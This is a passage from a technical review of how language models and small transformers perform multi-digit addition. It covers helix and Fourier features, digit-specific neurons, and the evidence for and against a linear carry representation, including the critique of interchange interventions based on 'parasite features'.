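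Patching the 20 heads achieves 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all 448, and patching 11 of the MLPs achieves 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that replacing the heads' outputs with helices for the operands, the sum or both preserved almost 80 per cent of the 20 heads' effect.

They also examined single neurons. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems while all the others stayed at their average values. They described the input to each of these neurons as

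$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T}c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\Big],$$

a mixture of lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with constants $c$ and $d$ fitted for each neuron. Patching in these fitted values gave roughly 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. In layers 14 to 18 the fits rely mainly on the waves in $a$ and $b$, and in later layers on those in $a+b$.

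These results show that GPT-J turns helices for the operands into a helix for the sum, but they don't show that it does so by multiplying cosines and sines, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. They take the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but a model that computed the sum by some other method might well represent it in the same format. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three at addition (98 per cent). The helix for the sum accounts for less of the effect on the answer in that model, possibly because Llama has a different kind of MLP.

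### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$\text{output}=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d.$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the directions the neuron reads, $d$ is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. Such a neuron could combine the two operands by reading one through $g$ and the other through $u$.

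*Arithmetic in the Wild* locates the combining step in the MLP of layer 18. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace for the sum right after this MLP, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Only 28 of the layer's MLP neurons, or 0.2 per cent, write mainly into that subspace. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the errors in the second test involved two large operands, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

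The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes onto the circle with its own period, where its neurons' contributions add up to a vector at the angle of the sum. For 36+59, the period-10 group should produce a vector at 180 degrees. When the researchers set the angles at layer 18 to those of another number, the model's answers shifted towards that number. But they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

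This goes further than the GPT-J analysis because it identifies the neurons that produce each angle. How they calculate it is less clear. On pure addition problems, every one of these neurons responds to both operands through both $g$ and $u$, so they don't simply multiply one operand by the other. Before this MLP, DAS could isolate the operands with only about 60 per cent accuracy, so the model may already have begun to merge them.

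### Rough size and remainder

A model can also reach 95 by combining an estimate of the sum's size with the sum's remainders after division by small numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7 per cent of new problems correctly.

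"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" converts the residual stream into token scores after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring answer is rarely correct but often within 10 of the right one. The paper also examines the scores that each MLP and attention module contributes. For 15+93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers, which fits the answer 108, while other modules favour numbers close to 108.

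Fourier analysis separates these two contributions. It splits the scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 into waves. Waves with long periods (low frequencies) rise and fall slowly and favour a broad range of numbers. Waves with short periods (high frequencies) favour every second, fifth or tenth number. Zhou and colleagues built a filter that removes chosen waves from a module's output and otherwise changes it as little as possible. With the dividing line at a period of about 10, they obtained these accuracies:

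| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. For 36+59, such an error would give 85 or 145 instead of 95. Without the short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6, which for the same sum could mean 93 or 98. Both results match the hypothesis.

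Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and that attention mainly handles the remainders. These roles overlap, however. Removing the short waves from the MLPs alone barely lowers accuracy. Accuracy is 78.4 per cent when they are removed from attention alone, but 27.1 per cent when they are removed from both, so the MLPs can partly compensate for their loss from attention.

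The filtering result may also not show that attention calculates the remainder, because the filter changes what later layers receive as well as what a module adds to the final scores. Attention might only carry the operands' last digits to the last position, and filtering out short waves could remove those digits before an MLP adds them. The result would look the same as if attention had calculated the remainder. That explanation would also fit better with GPT-J, where most heads move operands and MLPs combine them.

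The fine-tuned model's short waves come from its earlier training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, its scores had no prominent short waves. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by 1. GPT-2 Small reached only 54 per cent when trained on addition alone, but 100 per cent in all five runs when given number embeddings from a pretrained model. But pretrained embeddings contain more than periodic features, so the experiment doesn't show that the waves alone caused the improvement.

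### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, one path in the model estimates the rough size of the sum and another determines its last digit. A blog review of the paper gives an example of the second path. One feature, a unit that responds to a recognizable pattern, is active when one input ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The feature works like an entry in an addition table and applies to both 36+59 and 116+29.

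The rough path doesn't have to be exact, because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, so the error only has to be less than 5. Rounding both operands of 36+59 to the nearest ten gives 40+60=100, which is equally far from 95 and 105, but rounding only the second gives 36+60=96, which is close enough. This scheme needs no separate carry step, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the carry.

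The evidence comes from *Circuit Tracing*, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use a different method from patching. They replace a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then trace individual steps through this replacement model. This produces a graph of the steps for one prompt, which can show separate paths that an averaged patching map would merge. But the graph describes the replacement model, so it can miss whatever the replacement fails to imitate.

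The two paths resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. Looking up a digit pair, such as 6 and 9, and rotating around the period-10 circle give the same last digit for every sum, so one can't tell from the answers which method the model uses. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether separate units respond to separate digit pairs or a few units respond periodically to all pairs.

### Separate neurons for each digit

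Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that add column by column, as people learn to do in school. As an earlier section described, swapping the neurons for one column between two problems often changes only that digit of the answer. They selected the neurons using 1,000 three-digit addition problems without carries. For example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all contain 7+1 in the ones column. If a neuron's activation is similar for these three problems and different for problems with other ones digits, it gets a high Fisher score for the ones column, and they put it in the ones group.

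The interventions used 200 pairs of problems that share one operand, again without carries. The swaps were not perfectly specific. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the ones group raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of the answer that takes both its ones and tens digits from the source problem.

Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, it has a large hundreds group and, in layers 28 to 31, a tens group, which may detect a carry into the hundreds. It has no ones group at that point.

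Columns affect one another only when there is a carry. In 36+59, the ones group can compute that 6+9 ends in 5, and the tens group that 3+5 is 8, but the carry makes the answer 95 rather than 85. To test whether the ones group also supplies the carry, Baeumel and colleagues swapped it from 347+415=762, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231=578. The answer should be 572 if the group transfers only the digit, and 582 if it transfers the carry too. Over 200 pairs, answers with only the digit transferred gained the most probability, and answers that also included the carry gained much less. The same happened when they swapped a tens group whose column carried into the hundreds.

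Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. They selected neurons using only sums without carries, which made this outcome more likely. A neuron that responds only to carries would have been inactive on those sums, so it couldn't have scored highly.

### Digit directions that change with context

The accounts so far describe how models compute the sum. Yan studied how Llama-3-8B represents the sum afterwards, at the last position from layer 17 on, where the model no longer needs attention to other tokens. The problems were three-digit sums with answers from 200 to 999, so 336+259=595 can replace 36+59 as the example.

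For each value of a digit, Yan calculated a direction: the average activation for sums with that value minus the average for sums with other values. These averages covered only sums with the same context, which for the tens digit means the same hundreds digit. An edit then removes the old value and adds the new one:

$$h'=h-\beta\,u_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{new}}.$$

To change the tens digit of 595 from 9 to 6, the experimenter subtracts the direction for 9 and adds the direction for 6. The edit succeeds only if the model answers exactly 565. Yan compared three versions:

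| Edit | Source of the directions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | sums whose hundreds digit is also 5 | worked best |
| Transferred | sums with another hundreds digit, such as 2 | success collapsed |
| Rotated | the same sums, after a rotation fitted between the two contexts | recovered most of the success of direct edits |

Yan plots the success rates by layer without stating percentages. In layers 24 to 26, transferred edits succeeded less often the further they moved the digit, while the success rates of rotated edits stayed close to those of direct edits. Random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not help. The pattern was the same for ones digits, with the tens column as the context. Edits learned from one prompt wording also worked with two others, but much less well with a third.

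The failure of transferred edits shows that the model has no single direction for "tens digit 6" that works in every number. The success of rotated edits adds less, because Yan fits the rotation to the directions of the target context. The rotated directions match those almost perfectly, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 (1 would mean identical), so edits along them should have nearly the same effect. The good fit does show that the ten digits have the same arrangement relative to one another in each context, but it doesn't show what makes the arrangement rotate or how the model uses it.

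The turning increases with depth. For directions that represent the ones column sum, the average similarity between contexts is 0.94 at layer 17 and 0.41 at layer 28. On a fixed period-10 circle, a last digit would have the same direction in every number, and the early layers come close to this. One possible reason for the change in later layers, which Yan's experiments don't test, is that the model has to give a high score to the single token for 595 and not to every number that ends in 5.

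### Agreement on the last digit, disagreement on the tens

The accounts agree that models combine the operands at the last position, mostly in the middle layers, and represent the last digit partly separately from the rest of the number. They differ on how models compute the tens digit. With a period-100 circle or a rough estimate, the model gets 95 from the whole operands in one step, while adding the columns separately gives a tens digit of 8, which a carry must then raise to 9.

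The swap of the ones group from 347+415 into 347+231 helps test the two accounts. If the model combined a fairly exact size with a last digit, the size would stay near 578 and the last digit would change to 2, so the answer would be 582, the nearest number ending in 2. Separate columns would give 572, the type of answer that gained the most. This favours separate columns in Llama 3 8B, though not strongly. In some pairs the nearest number keeps the old tens digit, so both accounts predict the same answer, and the published averages don't separate these pairs from the others.

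The mechanisms may also coexist. Llama-3.1-8B has neurons with periods of 10 and 100, and in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, Baeumel and colleagues could change single digits by swapping groups of neurons. A neuron with period 10 depends only on the ones digits, so it could well belong to the ones group too. Neurons with period 100 depend on the last two digits, so sorting neurons by single columns can't fully describe them. No one has yet swapped only the period-100 neurons between sums with and without a carry, which would show whether they supply the tens digit with the carry included (the 9 in 95) or without it (8).

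## Locating the carry when two numbers are added

Some proposed mechanisms for adding 36 and 59 never compute the carry from 6+9, so whether a pretrained model represents the carry separately is a clue to how it adds. Researchers have looked for such a representation with probes, steering and interchange interventions.

### Carries that probes can read

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that linear probes can read carries from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But a probe can compute the carry from the two ones digits, so this result doesn't show that the model uses a carry.

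Interventions have had much less success. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, pushing activations along the direction of a carry probe had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Interchange interventions in the same study had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent on 64 held-out pairs (one pair and eight pairs). Since a patch with no effect gets about half of random pairs right, scores this low mean that either the carry differed within nearly all the pairs or the patch often damaged the answer. In both cases, the patched activations did not behave like a carry.

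### The benchmark's search for a carry

Mueller and colleagues used the carry as a test case in their benchmark. They took all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers and wrote each sum in six ways, four in words (such as "Q: How much is 17 plus 25? A:") and two as equations. At each layer they tried two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second operand, and kept the better one.

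They kept only pairs in which the model solves both problems. Gemma-2 2B has an accuracy of 65 per cent, so about 42 per cent of its pairs would remain if its errors were independent. The remaining pairs would tend to be the easier ones.

Half of the pairs are random. The other half flip the carry, as with 17+75 and 11+71. (The main text of the paper describes these as pairs that leave the carry unchanged, but its examples and its appendix show that they change it.)

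The table gives the IIA at the best layer for each method, with the average over all layers in brackets:

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 65% (54%) | 35% (31%) |
| Mask over single coordinates | 58% (47%) | 43% (33%) |
| Mask over principal components | 56% (37%) | 44% (32%) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 55% (38%) | 44% (32%) |
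| Full vector | 45% (35%) | 35% (29%) |

The masking methods choose from a fixed set of directions instead of learning new ones. The set may contain the activation's own coordinates, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many rarely active features). DAS did best in the benchmark overall, but in Gemma-2 all three masks beat it, and it did no better than patching the full vector.

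The methods can find variables in these models. On simple multiple-choice questions, DAS reaches an IIA of 91 per cent in Llama-3.1 for the position of the correct option and 100 per cent for the letter the model should give.

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 result as chance-level and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They offer two explanations besides the difference in tokenization. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store the carry in a form that linear methods can't isolate, such as an "onion" representation, in which several values share the same directions and differ in scale.

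### What 65 per cent can mean

A score of 65 per cent sounds as if the method had found most of a carry. The choice of pairs makes it much weaker evidence, because a patch that copies the whole answer, or only its tens part, passes carry-flipping pairs like 27+64 and 21+60. If all the carry-flipping pairs are of this kind and all digits are equally common, different patches should score as follows:

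| What the patch moves | Carry-flipping pairs | Random pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| The tens part of the answer | 100% | 7% | 53% |
| The carry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On random pairs, copying the tens part works only in the 6.7 per cent of cases where the tens columns of the two problems have the same sum. The full vector's best score in Llama-3.1, 45 per cent, is close to the score for copying the whole answer. DAS's 65 per cent is closer to the score for copying the tens part than to the score for a carry. Even if the DAS subspace passed all the carry-flipping pairs, it would have passed only 30 per cent of the random ones, fewer than a patch that does nothing would pass.

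The separate results for the two kinds of pairs described earlier also led Mueller and colleagues to conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer.

### More flexible maps

If a model stores the carry in a curved or scaled form, a non-linear transformation of the activations might find it where a rotation does not. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attempt, made in a competition based on the benchmark. The only team to enter the track for locating variables submitted two methods and improved on the earlier scores by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Arithmetic is only one of the track's five tasks, so a gain on the track as a whole does not show that the team found the carry.

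Too much flexibility can also make the test misleading. An alignment map is the function that translates an activation into the coordinates where the swap takes place. In DAS, it is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map may be any reversible function, however complicated, it can match any network to any algorithm. For example, the activations for 27+64 and 18+11 differ, so a sufficiently flexible map can distinguish the two problems, compute each carry, and translate the swapped carry back into an activation that produces the desired answer. The test would then succeed even if the model had no carry, because the map itself would compute the carry.

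Many researchers hoped that keeping the map linear would prevent this. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that it does not.

### How a parasite feature passes the test

Sutter and colleagues' argument relies on two directions in activation space. A discriminative direction separates prompts by some property, such as whether the ones digits produce a carry. A steering direction changes the output predictably when an experimenter pushes the activation along it, for example increasing the answer by 10. A model can have both directions without connecting them. If an alignment map adds the connection, turning a difference along the discriminative direction into a push along the steering direction, they call the result a parasite feature.

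When an experimenter swaps a single coordinate under a linear map, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big[r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,w.$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The intervention measures how far they differ along the direction $r$ and then moves the base activation along the direction $w$. Under a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction, and the formula reduces to one-dimensional DAS. Under a general linear map, they can differ as long as $r\cdot w=1$.

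Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for problems without one, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every problem, but pushing it below −3 lowers the answer by 10, and pushing it above 3 raises the answer by 10. This model has no working carry variable, because the coordinate that records the carry doesn't affect the answer.

A base problem with a carry is at (1, 0), and a source problem without one is at (−1, 0). A linear map can read along $r=(1,0)$ and write along $w=(1,2)$. The difference along $r$ is −2, so the patch moves the base by (−2, −4) to (−1, −4). The second coordinate is now below −3, and the answer drops by 10, as if the patch had removed a carry. A rotation can't do this. At best, it uses the diagonal between the two coordinates and moves the base to (0, −1), well short of the threshold.

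The general theorem says when such a map must exist. For a discriminative and a steering direction at right angles, $w$ is the discriminative direction plus $\lambda$ times the steering direction, and the amplification $\lambda$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{m+s}{2d}<\lambda<\frac{g}{v}.$$

Along the discriminative direction, each class of prompts lies at least $d$ from the midpoint, and prompts within one class differ by at most $v$. Along the steering direction, $s$ is the threshold at which the output changes, $m$ is the greatest distance of any prompt from the midpoint, and $g$ is the smallest distance between any prompt and the threshold. The lower limit on $\lambda$ makes the push strong enough to change the output whenever the two prompts differ in the property. The upper limit keeps small differences within a class from changing the output. In the example, $\lambda$ must be greater than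 1.5. If the problems with a carry were spread between 1 and 1.2 on the first coordinate, $\lambda$ would also have to be less than 15.

If the two limits leave any room for $\lambda$, a linear map exists under which the network passes every interchange intervention for the combined feature, even if the network itself does not connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify a difference, so the classes must already be further apart than the distance needed for steering. Ordinary DAS is therefore less prone to this false positive than a general linear map, but it can still produce one.

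To show that this happens in trained models, they invented a grammatical rule that no competent model of English would follow. Under this rule, sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They trained a map that let the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, and found the same in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, possibly because it had found a parasite too.

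### The case against a carry in Llama-3.1

Sutter and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on the benchmark's carry task. In their example, the base problem is 27+64=91 and the source is 18+11=29. The ones digits of 18 and 11 sum to 9, so the source has no carry, and patching the carry should change 91 to 81. This source is a better test than 21+60, whose answer is already 81. Copying the tens digit from 29 would give 21 and copying the whole answer would give 29, so an answer of 81 looks like good evidence for a carry.

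Their map first rotates the whole activation, as DAS does, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. The intervention swaps one of the two resulting coordinates. With this small addition, it worked well on problems outside the training data, where a one-dimensional rotation had not. (The benchmark's 65 per cent for DAS is not directly comparable, because it used 16 dimensions.) Taken alone, the accuracy would suggest that the carry had been there all along and that rotations were too rigid to isolate it.

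Three further results are evidence against that conclusion. The map reduces the question to a plane, and the experimenters moved activations to points all over it at layer 20, where the intervention worked best. Problems with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but the answer changed by +10 or −10 along the other. All the original problems lay in a central region where the answer did not change, as in the two-coordinate example. Sutter and colleagues made the same kind of plot for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, which the model does compute. In that plot, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

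They also trained the map to produce changes that no method of addition would produce. When the carry differed, the map had to change the answer by a chosen number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for each number. With a target of 3, for instance, patching the "carry" from 18+11 into 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. Since the map can be trained to make the carry change the answer by any of these amounts, its success with 10 is no evidence that the model itself uses the carry to add 10.

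Finally, they removed the two dimensions from the activations at layer 20. The model's accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random two-dimensional planes. About 45 per cent of problems have a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry and treated every problem as having none would get at most about 55 per cent right.

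Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop in accuracy in this last test doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the two dimensions. But compensation would have to work in an unusual way here, because the answer follows the wrong carry when the intervention swaps one in. A second copy of the carry elsewhere in the activation would still have the right value, so it would have to affect the answer when the first copy is missing but not when the first copy is wrong. Backup components of this kind exist, but nobody has shown one for the carry.

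The choice of layer gives another reason for doubt. *Arithmetic in the Wild* located the finished sum in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 18, so a carry at layer 20 would come too late to help produce it. The steering direction more likely shifts the sum itself, which would also explain why the map could change the answer by 3 or 7 as easily as by 10.

The evidence is less clear-cut than in the grammatical example, where gender has nothing to do with the number of a verb. A carry does determine the tens digit, so a connection between the two directions would make sense, and only the experiments count against it. Sutter and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1 may still represent the carry in a non-linear form. Their experiments show that an accurate intervention with a linear map isn't enough to establish that such a representation exists. Training the same map on an absurd target, such as a change of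 3, is an easy control for future searches, including non-linear ones.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Parasite features continue an older argument about subspace patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) described an illusion that also combines two directions. One separates the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it has the same value for all prompts but would change the output if activated. Patching along a direction between the two uses the difference between prompts on the first to activate the second, which changes the output.

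The example with two coordinates fits this description, and it shows how patching the full vector can expose the illusion. Replacing the base (1, 0) with the source (−1, 0) changes only the coordinate that later layers ignore, so the answer stays the same. A patch along the diagonal moves the base to (0, −1), which changes the coordinate that matters. If the steering threshold were −0.5 instead of −3, this patch would change the answer. Patching one subspace would then have more effect than patching the full vector, which makes no sense if the subspace holds the variable.

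Makelov and colleagues considered such subspaces unfaithful to the model because they rely on directions that have no effect on its output. Wu and colleagues, who had introduced Boundless DAS, disagreed in a reply published the same year. A real variable can lie partly along such directions too. Suppose that an early layer writes the carry along the diagonal, so that problems with a carry are at (1, 1) and problems without one at (−1, −1), and a later layer reads only the second coordinate. The diagonal is then the correct description of what the early layer wrote, although half of it has no effect later. By Makelov's criterion, a search that found this diagonal would have found an illusion. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.)

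Sutter and colleagues accept that relying on ineffective directions is not a fault in itself. They object to parasite features because these join two directions that the model uses independently. This includes Makelov's illusion as a special case, but also cases where both directions are active in normal use. In those cases, the discriminative direction may hold information that the model needs for another purpose.

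Their criterion is harder to apply, however, because deciding whether two directions are independent requires knowing something about how the model computes, which is what the search was supposed to find out. Sutter and colleagues don't give a full definition, but they say it should usually be enough that the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction does not affect what the other does. The carry fails the first condition, so for addition we have to rely on the second.

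### A network that needs a carry

The carry is easier to find in a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers. Such a network reads one column at a time, starting with the ones column, and writes that column's digit of the answer before it moves on. It keeps a hidden state from one step to the next. Later columns need only the carry from earlier columns, so the state must record it for the network to get the later digits right.

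For example, 3+1 in binary is 11+01=100. The ones column, 1+1, gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. In 2+1, or 10+01=11, the ones column is 0+1, which gives no carry. Suppose an experimenter replaces the network's state after the ones column of 3+1 with its state from the same point in 2+1. The network has already written a 0. It then adds 1+0 in the next column without a carry, writes a 1, and ends up with 010, or 2, instead of 4. The experimenter can replace the whole state without searching for a subspace, because nothing else in the state affects the remaining digits.

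A pretrained transformer has no such bottleneck. Llama-3.1 8B processes 17 and 25 as whole tokens, brings both to the last position at about the same depth, and outputs 42 as a single token. It can compute the tens digit from the two complete operands, so neither its architecture nor the task requires it to store a carry.

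## Long numbers and several operands

In a long sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on the digits in the ones column. For example, 555+444 is 999, but 555+448 is 1003, because the carry from the ones column passes through two columns whose digits add up to 9.

With two operands, a carry is either 0 or 1, and the carry into a column affects the carry out only if the column's digits add up to 9. With three operands, a carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and the carry in affects the carry out for four digit sums. An incoming 1 is enough to raise the outgoing carry if the digits add up to 9 or 19, but sums of 8 and 18 need an incoming 2. If the digits are random, one column in five has such a sum, compared with one in ten for two operands.

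### Small transformers trained only on addition

Researchers have been able to take addition apart most completely in small transformers that learn nothing else. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and three attention heads on sums of two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so it could not have memorized the answers. To write the thousands digit, for example, it combines three pieces of information, one from each head:

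- the last digit of the thousands column sum
- whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither
- whether the tens column produces a carry

Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP maps the 10·3·2=60 possible combinations to digits like a lookup table, but they did not test this. To measure the effect of each head, they replaced its output with its average. On problems without carries, removing the head for the column sum in this way raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

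This algorithm should fail when a carry comes from further away. In 445+555=1000, the hundreds digits add up to 9, as do the tens digits, so the thousands digit depends on a carry from the ones column, which the model does not use to compute that digit. The model handles 45+55=100 but is unreliable on longer carry chains like this one.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, added layers and put many more long carry chains into the training data. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems. All the accurate models that can add contain parts for the same algorithm, which labels each column 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. A U then takes its value from the column to its right. In 555+448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1, so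 both U's become 1, and the answer begins with 1.

In four of the models, Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between problems that differed only in the deciding carry. This changed only the answer digit that depends on the carry, and swaps between problems with the same carry left that digit unchanged. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the output switched abruptly, as expected for a variable with two values. Searches for a carry signal in Llama-3.1 8B have not found one that passes a comparable test.

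They also kept only 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model, the ones they had identified, and set the rest to their average activations. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 instead. In a harsher test, they kept the identified components and replaced the activations of the rest with those from different problems, and the model retained 62 per cent of its accuracy.

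The models seem to settle a long chain of carries only when they are about to write the digit that needs it, whereas the algorithm Quirke and colleagues first describe settles every carry by the "=" token position. Several heads deliver the same carry, so no single head is necessary. These models have about 10 million parameters, and the researchers do not claim that large language models work the same way. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, also studied small models, in which the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and the second handles the carries. The evidence for this division in three language models with 7 billion parameters is only suggestive.

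### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that pretrained models take a shortcut. To write a digit, they look at the next column to the right and ignore everything beyond it. If that column's digits add up to $t$ and the sum has $k$ operands, the model chooses the carry from

$$c\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\},\qquad c_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{9k}{10}\right\rfloor,$$

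where the brackets mean rounding down and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could arrive from further right. For 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13 and both options are 1, so the first digit is 1+2+1=4. For 147+255, they add up to 9 and the options are 0 and 1. The hypothesis says that the model then guesses, so it writes 3 half the time although the answer is 402.

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, with 100 problems of each type. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right:

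| Type of problem | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 10 or more | 252+163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, and a carry arrives | 246+155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, and no carry arrives | 256+142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them, but the models are right more often than a coin toss would be, so they seem to have some information about the ones column. The probe results are consistent with this. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, probes for the ones digit stayed below 24 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The paper takes this low accuracy as a sign that the models disregard the ones column.

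With more operands, more column sums are ambiguous and the predicted accuracy falls. The next table compares the prediction for the first digit of the answer with the models' accuracy. The test used 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers for each number of operands, without a worked example in the prompt. The column for random digits is a recalculation explained below.

| Operands | Largest carry | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
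|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 92.9% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 6 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 7 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

With one worked example in the prompt, the models' results are much closer to the prediction, though still below it for 8 to 11 operands. For two operands, Gemma reaches 98.0 per cent and Mistral 97.5, close to the predicted 97.4.

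That agreement is partly a coincidence. The published prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, with 10 of the 100 digit pairs. If the digits are random, a model that guesses whenever the sum is 9 should be right 95 per cent of the time overall. The models score higher because they do better than guessing in those cases. Guessing at random is also a poor strategy with more operands. If a column of three digits adds up to 8, only an incoming carry of 2 changes the outgoing carry, and three random digits in the ones column produce a carry of 2 only 12 per cent of the time. A model could therefore look just one digit ahead and still beat the prediction, so, contrary to the paper, the prediction is not an upper bound.

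Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as one token, got at least 99 per cent of the hundreds digits right on all five types of problem in the first table. Its accuracy on the thousands digit, which is in a different token, stays high when the hundreds digits produce the carry by themselves, but drops sharply when the carry starts in the tens column, as in 111382+111634=223016. Llama can follow a chain of carries inside a token, but it seems to use only the first digit of the next token to predict whether a carry will come from it.

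All of this evidence comes from probes and the models' answers. Nobody has changed the activations that carry the ones digits to see whether the first digit changes too.

### A carry with decimals

*The Shape of Addition* explains the same kind of mistake without a fixed limit on how far a model looks. It proposes that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, called the carry potential, and then rounds it down. The potential at a column is the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column:

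$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the column sum $j$ places to the right. In 123+392+136, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. The potential at the hundreds place is 1.4+0.11=1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5+1=6 and the whole answer is 651.

The researchers assume that the model's estimate contains random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance that noise pushes the estimate past a whole number is

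$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

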